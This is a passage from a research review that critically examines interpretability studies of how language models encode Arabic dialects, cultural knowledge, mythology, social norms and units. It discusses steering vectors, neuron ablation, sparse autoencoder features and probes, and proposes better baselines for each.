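The vector did much better than the neurons everywhere except in Fanar's Saudi Arabic, where neither helped. In Fanar's Moroccan Arabic, the vector also lowered fluency from 3.9 to 2.2 and coherence from 3.7 to 2.5.

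The contrast was sharper when the prompt was in MSA. Amplifying the neurons produced no dialect, while adding the vector did. An automatic judge scored the answers this time, using the same scale, and gave ALLaM's 4.1 for Egyptian and 2.6 for Saudi. Fanar's answers never scored above 2.2, so the model mostly stayed in MSA even with the vector.

Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that models represent dialect mainly in a form distributed across many units. To support this, they measured how much of the steering vector the selected neurons could produce, as a share of its squared length. The selected neurons covered 5% to 21%, depending on the model and the city, while equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers covered 3% to 19%. For the Moroccan city of Rabat in ALLaM, the selected neurons covered 19.3% and random ones 18.9%. In ALLaM, only the Cairo and Beirut neurons were clearly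 better than chance. In Fanar, all six sets were, but by only two to five percentage points. The selected neurons therefore cannot produce most of the vector, and much of their coverage is no more than would be expected from any neurons.

The failure with MSA prompts may have a simpler explanation. Amplifying a neuron multiplies its activation, so it has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero. The researchers picked neurons that are active on particular varieties, and the dialect sets barely overlapped with the MSA set, so many of the dialect neurons were probably inactive when the prompt was in MSA. Adding a vector works whether or not anything is already active. A fairer comparison would set the neurons to the values they usually have on Egyptian text. Until someone does that, the result shows that amplification isn't enough, but the same neurons might still bring out a dialect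 if they were activated.

### Does the vector carry a style or a bundle of dialect words?

Elozeiri and colleagues gave ALLaM an Egyptian prompt to rephrase a sentence about television programmes. Without steering, the model began its answer with the standard كثير منا ("many of us"). With the steering vector, it began with the Egyptian كتير مننا and later used مش, an Egyptian word for "not". These word choices are surface cues. The researchers didn't test whether the vector also changes how the model makes a request or softens a refusal, which Egyptians may do in their own way. Their annotators and automatic measures rated how Egyptian the text sounded, and dialect words alone could make it sound Egyptian.

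They give two reasons for thinking that the models have learned more than surface cues. First, when they plotted the average hidden states for ten cities, neighbouring cities such as Beirut and Aleppo were close together, which they take as a sign that the models have internalised a geography of Arabic. But neighbouring dialects also share vocabulary, so word counts might well produce a similar map. Second, the dialect neurons are concentrated in late layers, with 70% of ALLaM's in layers 29 to 31 of 32. They infer that dialect is not mainly a matter of cues processed in early layers, such as spelling. But a model also selects its next word in late layers, so neurons there could simply make dialect words more likely.

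The arithmetic of the last layer shows how a steering vector could amount to a word list. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the model multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix *W* to give every token in its vocabulary a score. If we add the vector at that point, the scores become

*W*(*h* + α*v*) = *Wh* + α*Wv*.

The term α*Wv* adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the text is about. If مش gains one point more than its standard equivalent, the odds of choosing it over that equivalent rise by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in every sentence. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers can adapt its effect to the context, for example by raising the scores of verb forms that fit the sentence.

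The researchers' comparison of layers is consistent with this. In ALLaM, adding the vector in the last layers gave the highest scores from an automatic dialect identifier, but the judge's ratings of quality and authenticity did not improve correspondingly. The researchers therefore used layers 19 and 20, where the vector may well do more than add bonuses, but the study has no word-list baseline to show how much more.

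Researchers could easily build such a baseline by giving each token a fixed bonus according to how much more common it is in Egyptian than in MSA. They could then test whether Egyptian readers still prefer the vector's output to the baseline's. They could also block the most distinctive dialect words while the vector is active and ask readers whether the text still seems Egyptian. If readers can't tell, the vector was only changing the model's vocabulary.

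Hong Kong and mainland film titles would allow a more direct test because they come in pairs, with two titles for the same film. One could compute a vector from titles in a single script, excluding any that contain Cantonese or English, and add it to a model's activations while the model writes a bank slogan. The vector could not reflect dialect words, and few words from the titles would suit the slogan.

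### Removing cultural knowledge

The other interventions concern cultural knowledge, such as what people eat or how they celebrate, not style. They are still useful because anyone who removes a supposed Hong Kong style from a model will also have to show that the removed part did more than detect a name, and that the model didn't need it for every task.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that help six open models answer multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions. One question asks for a common snack for preschool children in the UK. If *n* is a neuron's activation and *P* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the neuron's score is

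*n* × ∂*P*/∂*n* ≈ *P*(*n*) − *P*(0).

The right-hand side is how much the probability would fall if the neuron were silenced. Measuring that directly would take a separate run for each of the more than one million neurons in Gemma 3 12B. The approximation gives scores for all of them at once.

Some neurons score highly only because they help with multiple-choice questions in general. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore subtracted each neuron's score on a version with the answer options but no question. They also removed neurons that handle country names. This left 8,087 neurons in Gemma 3 12B, fewer than 1% of the total. They chose these neurons using questions about food, sport and work, then tested them on questions about education, family and holidays. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "off" means the neurons were set to zero.

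| Test | Gemma 3 12B, intact | Cultural neurons off | Random neurons off | Llama 3.1 8B, intact | Cultural neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life, new topics | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| Cultural facts | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| Etiquette | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| Common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
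| Does a text answer a question? | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 55.8 |

The damage was largely confined to cultural questions in Gemma but was much broader in Llama. Llama's accuracy on common sense fell by 25 points, and it did no better than guessing (50%) on the last test. Its "cultural" neurons evidently contribute a good deal to general tasks too.

No single neuron controlled the model's answers about a whole culture. Gemma's highest-scoring neuron helped with only 29% of the questions the model answered with confidence, and those questions covered many countries and topics. The top neuron for Iran helped with 38% of the Iranian questions and with some about neighbouring Azerbaijan. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold particular pieces of knowledge. An internal state for Hong Kong style would have to respond to most Hong Kong texts, whatever their subject, but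 it could be a direction spread over many neurons, which tests of single neurons could miss.

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with sparse autoencoder features rather than individual neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To remove a feature, they subtracted its direction from the hidden state, using the same formula as in amnesic probing. The largest effect was at layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B, where removing ten features lowered accuracy on cultural multiple-choice questions from 0.57 to 0.31, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Removing ten random features made little difference.

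That comparison is weaker than it sounds because Zou and colleagues report that the randomly chosen features had activations close to zero, so removing them should do little, whatever they represent. They also tested only questions with cultural content, so the model may have become worse at multiple-choice questions in general. Removing ten equally active features with no link to culture, and adding a test without cultural content, such as common-sense reasoning, would show how much of the drop is specific to culture.

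### Could the features simply detect country names?

BLEnD's questions name the country they are about, and a model needs that name to answer correctly. For example, it can't reliably pick the right snack for British children without using the words "the UK". Removing a neuron that only detects the country's name would therefore make the answers worse, and so would removing one that stores knowledge about the country.

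To separate them, Yamamoto and colleagues wrote short reading exercises in which the answer is always a country. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one, and goes to work there. The model is asked which country he went to. To answer, it must keep track of the country's name but needs no knowledge of the country. The researchers excluded neurons that ranked in the top 1% on one half of the exercises and used the other half as a test.

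The filter made a large difference in two of the six models. When the researchers used it to choose which cultural neurons to switch off, Llama 3.1 8B still got 96% of the test exercises right, and Microsoft's phi-4 got all of them right. When they chose the neurons without the filter, accuracy fell to 0% and 0.1%, respectively. Guessing would score about 25%, so these two models had apparently stopped giving usable answers. The filter made little difference in the other four models.

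The exercises only identify neurons that help a model copy a name from the text to the answer. A neuron might instead react to the word "Iran" and pass the signal on to wherever the model stores facts about Iranian food. Such a neuron could be unimportant in the exercise about Matthew's internship, so the filter would not remove it. Replacing the country's name with an indirect reference, such as a city or a well-known landmark, would be a harder test.

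Zou and colleagues have no comparable filter, and their selection actually favours name detectors. They gave each feature two scores for a country *C*:

specificity = average activation for *C* − average activation for other countries

injection effect = average activation when the question names *C* − average activation for the same questions without a country

A feature that responded to the word "Greece" and nothing else would score highly on both.

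They argue that their features are more abstract than this because the same ones stay prominent when they paraphrase a question, but the paraphrases keep the country's name. For example, they reword "What is the most famous traditional sport in" a country as "Of all traditional sports, the most famous in" that country, and a detector for the word "Greece" would respond equally to both. They also compare questions with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In the last layers, a country's top five features overlapped by about 25% between the two formats, compared with less than 10% for different countries. Both formats contain the country's name, which could produce all of that overlap.

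A name detector could also explain the fall from 0.57 to 0.31. One question asks for the most famous traditional sport in the UK, with ping pong, silat, soccer and wrestling as options, each a sensible answer for some country. If the model no longer represented which country the question was about, it would have little basis for choosing, even if everything it had learned about sport was intact.

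This problem is easier to avoid when studying style than when studying knowledge. A researcher can show a model Hong Kong slogans that never mention Hong Kong, select features by their response to them, and leave the label out of the test.

### Is culture separate from language inside a model?

Much of Hong Kong's writing is recognisable by its Cantonese, so it would help to know whether models encode culture separately from language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, argue that to a considerable extent they do. They studied six cultures, each paired with one language, such as Danish, Persian or Chinese. They used the entropy measure described above to identify language neurons from Wikipedia articles and culture neurons from MUREL, a collection of 69 datasets that they assembled. They then removed any culture neuron that was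 also a language neuron for the paired language.

On average, 57% of the culture neurons remained, and the researchers call these "pure" culture neurons. To see what they do, they switched them off and measured perplexity on texts from each culture:

exp( −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens) ).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the pure neurons raised perplexity about 76% as much as switching off all the culture neurons did, and it barely changed perplexity on texts from other cultures.

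However, the subtraction removes less language than it appears to. Wikipedia is written in one formal register, while MUREL includes proverbs, poems, slang, dialect and survey answers. A neuron that responds to colloquial but not encyclopaedic German would count as pure German culture, as would one that fell just outside the 1% cut-off for language. MUREL also mixes values, knowledge and style, so we can't tell from a rise in perplexity which of them the model has lost.

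Yamamoto and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in Gemma 3 12B. After the subtraction, only 60 Danish and 80 German neurons were left. Switching off the pure neurons had little effect on perplexity or on answers to cultural questions. They suspect that most of the original culture neurons were language neurons. Their attempt doesn't clearly refute the original result, because they used the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, while Namazifard and Galke used the base version. The two groups also find culture neurons in different places, one in the upper layers and the other in the lower and middle layers.

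Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, find language more influential than country. They took 50 BLEnD questions, asked each about seven countries, and put it in the language variety of each country, so that a question about South Korea also appeared in Mexican Spanish. For every answer by the small model Gemma 2 2B, they traced which internal features influenced which others. The result is a network of links with different strengths. If *a*ₑ and *b*ₑ are the strengths of link *e* in two such networks, their overlap is

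Σ min(*a*ₑ, *b*ₑ) / Σ max(*a*ₑ, *b*ₑ),

which is 1 for identical networks and 0 for networks with nothing in common.

When the question was in American English, the overlap was 0.56 between the United States and Britain, 0.54 between Spain and Mexico, and 0.17 between South Korea and Spain. When the country stayed the same and the language changed from English to Korean, the overlap was 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers infer that models organise cultural knowledge by language.

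But swapping the country alters only a word or two, while translating the question alters every token in it and the answer as well. A question about the boiling point of water might show just as little overlap between English and Korean. Cho and colleagues report no comparison with questions unrelated to culture. They also didn't intervene on the networks, so it is unknown which links the answers depend on.

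There is some evidence that models use some of the same neurons for cultural knowledge in different languages. Yamamoto and colleagues identified their neurons with questions in English, then had the models answer open questions about each place in its local language. Switching those neurons off lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 44% to 21%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 39%. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 51% to 43%, compared with 49% for random neurons. A model could therefore process English and Korean very differently and still rely on some of the same neurons for what it knows about Korea.

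For regions that share a written language, the overlap between questions was 0.89 to 0.97 for American and British English, about 0.7 for the Spanish of Spain and Mexico, and 0.06 to 0.38 for South and North Korean. Cho and colleagues do not explain the Korean result. They used GPT-4o to translate the questions, so the overlaps may largely reflect how differently it worded the two versions. An American and a British version could easily differ only in the spelling of one word.

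### Steering towards a culture

People rarely tell a chatbot which country they want an answer for, and models often guess wrong. GPT-4o says pumpkins are orange when asked their colour in Japanese, but correctly says green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with questions about names, cities and customs. They asked the same questions in English after a statement such as "I live in Turkey", and in Turkish without the statement. Gemma 2 9B did 35 percentage points better with the statement, and the larger Gemma 2 27B did 22 points better.

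Adding a single local word to the start of the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap. The word doesn't indicate which names or cities are common in Turkey, so it must prompt the model to use what it already knows. One Cantonese word in a request for a slogan could do the same, and the many changes that followed would all depend on that word.

To find the layers responsible, the researchers used activation patching. They gave the model an English prompt asking whether George or Sergey is a common name "here", with the options numbered 1 and 2, and a Russian translation with the options lettered A and B. They then copied the hidden state of the last token from the Russian run into the English run, one layer at a time. The labels differ so that the researchers can tell what was copied. If the English run answers with a letter, the copy carried over the answer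 from the Russian run, but if it answers with Sergey's number, the copy carried something more general that makes the model prefer the Russian name.

The researchers computed a steering vector at the layers that mattered, using the difference between prompts with a cultural context and prompts without one. Vectors made for one task also worked on another, for example from people's names to their cities, and across languages. Steered stories were more varied and less stereotyped than stories from prompts that named the country.

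This is good evidence that the models contain something general, but it may be a general label. If half the prompts say "I live in Russia" and the other half don't, the difference between them includes the model's internal representation of that sentence. Adding it back would have the same effect as stating that the user is in Russia, and the later layers would produce the usual associations. The written sentence also transfers from names to cities. Veselovsky and colleagues also report preliminary evidence for a universal vector, which moves answers towards whichever culture goes with the language of the prompt. Since a vector that works for every culture can't contain the style of any one of them, it looks more like an instruction to answer for the place where people speak that language.

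Zou and colleagues also steered, by adding combinations of their features, and report that this improved accuracy more than a prompt naming the culture did. For Llama 3.1 8B, they give average accuracies of 0.58 with neither, 0.63 with the prompt and 0.66 with steering. Those averages don't match the scores they list for eight countries, which average 0.60, 0.65 and 0.65. On the listed scores, steering did no better than the prompt in Llama and slightly better in Gemma 2 9B, at 0.62 compared with 0.59.

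*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to removing the labels that identify a country. The researchers collected 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries, removed the countries' names, and trained a linear classifier to identify the country from Gemma 2 9B's hidden states. It reached an average F1 score of 53%, against 4.5% for guessing. Country names can't explain that result, but the many foods, cities and institutions mentioned in the statements can.

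The researchers then chose the sparse autoencoder features that carry the most information about the country, and averaged their activations over each country's statements to get what they call a Cultural Embedding. When prompts gave no hint of a country, 33% of the responses were closest to the United States embedding and 27% to the United Kingdom embedding. To steer the model toward a country, they subtracted the average embedding of the other countries from that country's embedding, converted the difference back into a direction in the hidden states, and added it at every layer.

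In Gemma 2 9B, steering often produced more culturally faithful stories than a prompt that said "I am from" the country. Two language models compared the stories and rated the steered one more faithful in 48% of cases and the prompted one in 24%. The rest were ties, including every case where the two judges disagreed. Steered stories also won on the rarity of their cultural references, by 53% to 17%. Steering helped even when the prompt already named the country, so the vector has an effect beyond that of the country's name.

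Steering probably adds content. One feature shared by Mediterranean countries responds to olives and olive oil, and most countries share one for tea. Mentioning a less famous dish can make a story more faithful and its references rarer without changing its plot or tone. This would be the templated localisation that Bhatt and colleagues describe, with better cultural references. Their method could be used to test this by blanking out the names, foods and places in the steered stories and checking whether the stories for Greece and Japan still differ more than unsteered ones do.

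Even if adding a vector changed the tone, that wouldn't show that the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it. Amplifying the olive feature strongly enough will put olives into almost any story, but the model may not rely on that feature when someone asks it to sound Greek. To find out, researchers would have to remove the direction while the model responds to a normal request and check whether the tone changes.

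## Can a model hold a cultural distinction that its answers do not show?

A model may encode more about a culture than its ordinary answers show. If so, a dull imitation of a Hong Kong slogan is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode Hong Kong style. Two earlier results suggest this. Jackson and colleagues used a probe to identify nationality from Gemma's hidden states, even though the full texts showed no reliable difference, and models generally sorted slogans better than they wrote them. But the persona in the prompt may explain the first result, and writing slogans may be harder than sorting them.

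The studies that look most closely at this gap concern gods, social norms and units of measurement, not style. Their findings would extend to style if a model's hidden states tracked Hong Kong style in texts without labels or telltale words, while the model's own writing lacked it. Researchers would also have to get the model to write in that style without describing it. Otherwise the hidden states may record only that a text is from Hong Kong, without the detail needed to write another like it, just as many people can recognise a Scottish accent but can't imitate one.

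### Naming the gods of ten cultures

The widest gap between what models encode and what they answer comes from a study of mythology. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) takes 27 roles from an index of folklore motifs and records who fills each one in ten traditions. The divine smith, for example, is Hephaestus in Greek mythology and Ilmarinen in Finnish. It tests 18 open models, with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters, on the resulting 270 items.

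For the probe, the researchers gave each model a sentence saying, for example, that Ilmarinen embodies the role of divine smith, with no mention of Finland. They averaged the hidden states of the name's tokens and trained a linear classifier to identify the culture from the result. At each model's best layer, the classifier was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier given only the spelling of the names scored 60%, presumably helped by patterns such as the "-inen" in Ilmarinen and Väinämöinen. The probe significantly beat this baseline in 17 of the 18 models.

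The researchers then asked each model for the name of the smith in Finnish mythology. They worded every question in five ways and counted an item as correct if most of the answers were correct. They also ran a multiple-choice version that listed the ten figures who fill the role.

| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
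| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions but lose them when turning hidden states into words. As evidence, they sorted every item by whether the probe picked the right culture and whether the model gave the right name. The 65% and 18% below are their averages over the models, and the other two figures follow from the probe's average of 79%.

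| | Right name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | about 14% | 65% |
| Probe wrong | about 3% | 18% |

The paper calls the items in the 65% group "decoding-suppressed", and this is the largest group in every model. But the table would look almost the same if the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy were unrelated. The probe got 79% of the items right and models gave a wrong name for 83%, so 66% of the items would fall in this group by chance. (The 17% of right names is below the 26% reported for free answers, presumably because the sorting scores the answers differently.) Models named the right figure for about 18% of the items the probe got right and 14% of those it got wrong. If the output depended on the information the probe reads, one would expect a larger difference.

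### Does the failure lie at the output?

Producing a name from a culture and a role, as the model must, is harder than identifying the culture from a name, as the probe does. Someone may recognise Turisas as a Finnish name without knowing that he is a god of war, let alone being able to name him when asked. The probe uses only the name's hidden states, which the role can't influence because it comes later in the sentence.

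The probe may also rely on spelling more than the baseline suggests, because the baseline learned spelling patterns from the names in the training set, while a language model is trained on huge numbers of Finnish words. Invented names that look Finnish would test this. If the probe labelled them Finnish as confidently as the real names, it would be detecting Finnish spelling rather than knowledge of the myths.

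The multiple-choice version partly addresses the objection about difficulty, since the model must choose among ten options just as the probe does. Chelombitko and colleagues argue that the remaining fall of 41 points, from 67% to 26%, therefore happens when the model generates the answer. But the model still only has to recognise the right name, because it is on the list. In five models, including Gemma 4 31B, multiple choice scored higher than the probe, so the probe's score can't be an upper limit on the accuracy of those models' output.

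Some of the questions are unclear without the list of ten options. For the study's item "Death for breaking tabu", the expected Greek answer is Semele, and for "Thunder-god's weapon" it is Zeus. If the questions used these descriptions unchanged, a model that named Zeus's thunderbolt was marked down for a sensible answer. The list makes the intended answer much easier to guess. Having people familiar with the myths answer the same open questions would show how many have only one reasonable answer.

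The wrong answers also don't look much like suppressed knowledge. According to the researchers, they tend to be refusals, hedges or plausible figures from the right tradition. A model that names the wrong Finnish god still shows the cultural distinction but gets the particular fact wrong. When a model got all five versions of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If a name like Zeus were displacing a Finnish name the model had already retrieved, it should appear more consistently.

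In the multiple-choice test, 49% of the errors on Roman questions were the Greek option, which is some evidence of a pull towards Greek mythology. However, five of the 27 roles have the same answer in both traditions, such as Apollo and Prometheus. Unless the researchers merged these duplicates, a model choosing randomly between the two identical names would pick the "Greek" one in about 9% of all Roman questions, which would account for nearly half of these errors.

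Chelombitko and colleagues used the logit lens to see where in the model the right name emerges. This method applies the model's last step to the hidden states of earlier layers to show which token they favour. The right name became the top prediction for at least 5% of the items only in the last 12% of the layers. This late appearance alone doesn't show that the model retrieved the name and then suppressed it, which should make the name more likely in some layers and less likely in later ones. In a small patching experiment, the researchers copied hidden states between prompts for two cultures. This changed the model's preferred name most often when they copied states in the last quarter of the layers. The states in those layers largely contain the finished answer, so copying them would carry the answer over in any case.

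Changing the language of the question gives better evidence that models hold names they don't produce. The researchers repeated the questions in a living language associated with each tradition, such as Finnish or Mandarin. English did better by 24 percentage points for Greek mythology and 18 for Egyptian, while the local language did better by 6 for Finnish and 7 for Chinese. When an item counted as recovered if either language produced the name, recovery was 8 points higher than with the better single language. A comparison with extra English wordings suggested that more attempts alone didn't explain the gain. The model therefore held some names that a prompt in one language didn't elicit. This supports a real gap between what a model holds and what it answers, but a much smaller one than the 53 points between the probe and the free answers.

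### When does the right culture appear inside the model?

A model could also go wrong before the output, while identifying which culture a question concerns. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) traced this process by training decoders that turn hidden states into sentences. They asked a model a question about a named country, followed by an instruction to answer with a single term. They then gave the instruction's hidden states, one layer at a time, to a second language model that never received the question, and asked it what the first model was thinking about.

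One question was about snacks in South Korean shopping malls. At layers 10 to 14, the decoder's output was about popular snacks in Japan, and at layer 18 it was about Korean snacks. Hotteok, the filled pancake that the model gave as its answer, appeared at layer 22. Across two sets of questions and three models, the topic generally appeared first, then the country, then the answer.

The country appeared later for places that are presumably rarer in the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the right country first appeared at layer 12.8 on average for questions about China and at layer 21.9 for Algeria. Yu and colleagues suggest correcting models at the middle layers, where they identify the culture. Chelombitko and colleagues diagnose the problem differently and recommend working on the output. Both diagnoses could be right, since a model may identify Algeria late and also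 have trouble recalling an Algerian dish.

A decoder's fluent sentences may be guesses. In one of the tests on Llama, Japan was the most common wrong country for all ten countries. This may be Llama's default, or what the decoder writes when the hidden states contain little it can use. Counting how often the decoder mentions Japan for physics questions would help to separate the two explanations. All the example questions name their country, so the order of events may show only how long the name takes to influence later tokens. A story that doesn't name its country could follow a different order.

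The decoder's failure to identify a country doesn't prove that the model lacks the distinction either. The decoder identified the United States in 38% of cases and Ethiopia in 44%, averaged over Llama's layers, although Llama surely encodes more information about the United States. Yu and colleagues link this to models' tendency to default to an American setting. A model's hidden states may show the default country less clearly than a country that departs from the default.

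### Following a false norm while knowing the true one

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, compared models' multiple-choice answers with their written advice on questions about social norms. Their test set, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented custom is to set it aside. The model either chooses between opening the present right away and setting it aside, or writes its own advice. Two language models judged whether the written advice matched the custom, and they agreed with human judges about 86% of the time.

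| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, no country named | 69.9% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Right choice, country named | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| The same, corrected for guessing | 51% | 67% | 75% |
| Matching advice, no country named | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Matching advice, country named | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that models recognise the right behaviour far more often than they produce it. But the recognition test offers only two options, so random guessing gets half the choices right on average. If a model recognises the right answer in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*a* − 1. Using *k* instead of *a* removes nearly all of the gap between recognition and production, and reverses the gap in Llama. The formula is crude because a model can also pick whichever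 option sounds more polite, without relying on the country's norm, which would inflate the choice scores further.

Some free answers also missed the expected behaviour without being wrong. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths and a long walk, while the documented norm was to spend time with family. The researchers read 60 answers that only partly matched the norm, and 36 of them gave accurate advice for the country but left out the expected behaviour. The same can happen when a writer is asked for a Hong Kong slogan, since many good slogans contain neither a rhyme nor a joke.

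In their other experiment, the researchers gave the model a false norm along with the country, such as a statement that Indonesians open gifts immediately. Matching advice fell to 17.6% in Llama, 16.2% in Gemma and 42.9% in Qwen. To find out whether the models still had access to the true norm, the researchers blocked every token after the user's message from attending to the false norm, either in all layers or only in a band around the middle. Attention is the mechanism by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens.

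| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right when given only the country** | | |
| False norm stated | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| False norm blocked in the middle layers | 66.0% | 73.2% |
| False norm blocked in all layers | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| **Model is wrong when given only the country** | | |
| False norm stated | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| False norm blocked in the middle layers | 20.0% | 28.9% |
| False norm blocked in all layers | 13.9% | 25.8% |

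Blocking a later band of layers did not have this effect, nor did blocking the statement of the country or an equally long piece of the situation. Arif and colleagues infer that the false norm overrides the models' knowledge without erasing it.

When all layers were blocked, the right answers were almost certain to return, because the block has nearly the same effect as deleting the sentence that states the norm, and the upper half of the table contains only cases that the model gets right without that sentence. The middle-layer result is stronger evidence because later tokens could still attend to the norm in every other layer. It shows that the norm influences the answer mainly through a few layers, but not that the model represented the true custom while giving the wrong advice.

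Reordering the prompt is a cleaner test because it neither adds nor removes information. When the false norm came before the country instead of after it, matching advice rose from 18% to 39% in Llama, from 15% to 44% in Gemma and from 48% to 81% in Qwen. The models evidently encoded knowledge that they did not use with the original order. Adding a remark that the user doubts the norm raised the figures further, but the remark also hints at the answer, since doubt that people open gifts at once suggests that they wait.

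### Can the hidden states tell a true norm from a false one?

Arif and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' hidden states to predict, before a model began its answer, whether it would resist the false norm. The probe's AUC was 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen, compared with 0.65, 0.68 and 0.68 for a baseline that counted the words in the prompt. So the hidden states predicted resistance much better than the words did. The comparison is fairer than many because the researchers kept scenarios with the same norm together when they split the data, and ranked the scores within each country. But both classifiers predict resistance rather than culture, and most of the signal was present when the prompt gave the false norm without naming the country.

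To isolate the model's reaction to a norm that doesn't fit the country, the researchers computed

*I* = *h*(country and norm) − *h*(country) − *h*(norm) + *h*(neither),

where each *h* is the hidden state just before the answer for a prompt with those parts. The result is what the country and the norm contribute together beyond their separate effects. Subtracting the average *I* for true norms from the average for false ones gives a direction, which the researchers built without using the models' answers. At the best layer, it separated false norms from true ones with an AUC of 0.69 in Llama, 0.67 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

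The answers reflect this distinction less well. When a stated norm contradicted what Llama would otherwise have said, Llama adopted it 85% of the time if it was true and 74% if it was false. Used as a yes-or-no test of whether the norm is true, those decisions have an AUC of about 0.56. The comparison is rough because the cases differ and a graded score usually has a higher AUC than a yes-or-no decision. Still, a study of style could look for the same kind of result, a difference inside the model that its answers show only faintly.

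Training on examples that correct false norms raised the AUC of this direction to between 0.94 and 0.98, and the models then resisted 85% to 92% of the false norms. The original models may therefore have followed false norms partly because their internal distinction was weak, and not only because they failed to use it.

### Recognising a user's country but answering in the wrong units

The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is closer to style, because both express the same temperature. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) built 4,992 conversations with users from ten countries, and 3,672 of these end in a question about a measurement or a price. For example, a user might give a French phone number while discussing a thermometer in a photo, then ask what temperature it shows. The researchers told the model to suit its answer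 to the user's cultural background, but didn't tell it what that was.

When asked directly where each user came from, the best model in each of four families was right about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. Their use of the right unit or currency improved much more slowly. People who had lived in the relevant countries chose the right one 91% of the time, so the clues were clear enough. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap in the strongest models, but smaller models still fell short.

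Miao and colleagues say that models infer the user's background but fail to apply it. But they measured the two abilities with separate prompts and didn't examine hidden states. A model asked about a thermometer may not work out where the user lives unless asked to. Probing for the user's country while the model answers the temperature question would show whether the model infers the country but doesn't use it, or never infers it at all.

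The remaining conversations, about whether a time such as 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening" or whether an amount is "few" or "some", come closer still to style. Filling a neutral conversation with clues about the user's country changed 6% to 9% of the answers on average in three of the larger models. The researchers set no right answers because usage varies within each country, so it is unknown how many of these changes would suit the users.

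Once a model has inferred that a user is French, it needs only one familiar rule to choose Celsius. But models had trouble with Hong Kong slogans even though Wang and colleagues' prompts named the region, so the difficulty must arise after the region is identified. The models may encode the style but be unable to write in it, or they may encode too little of it to guide the writing.
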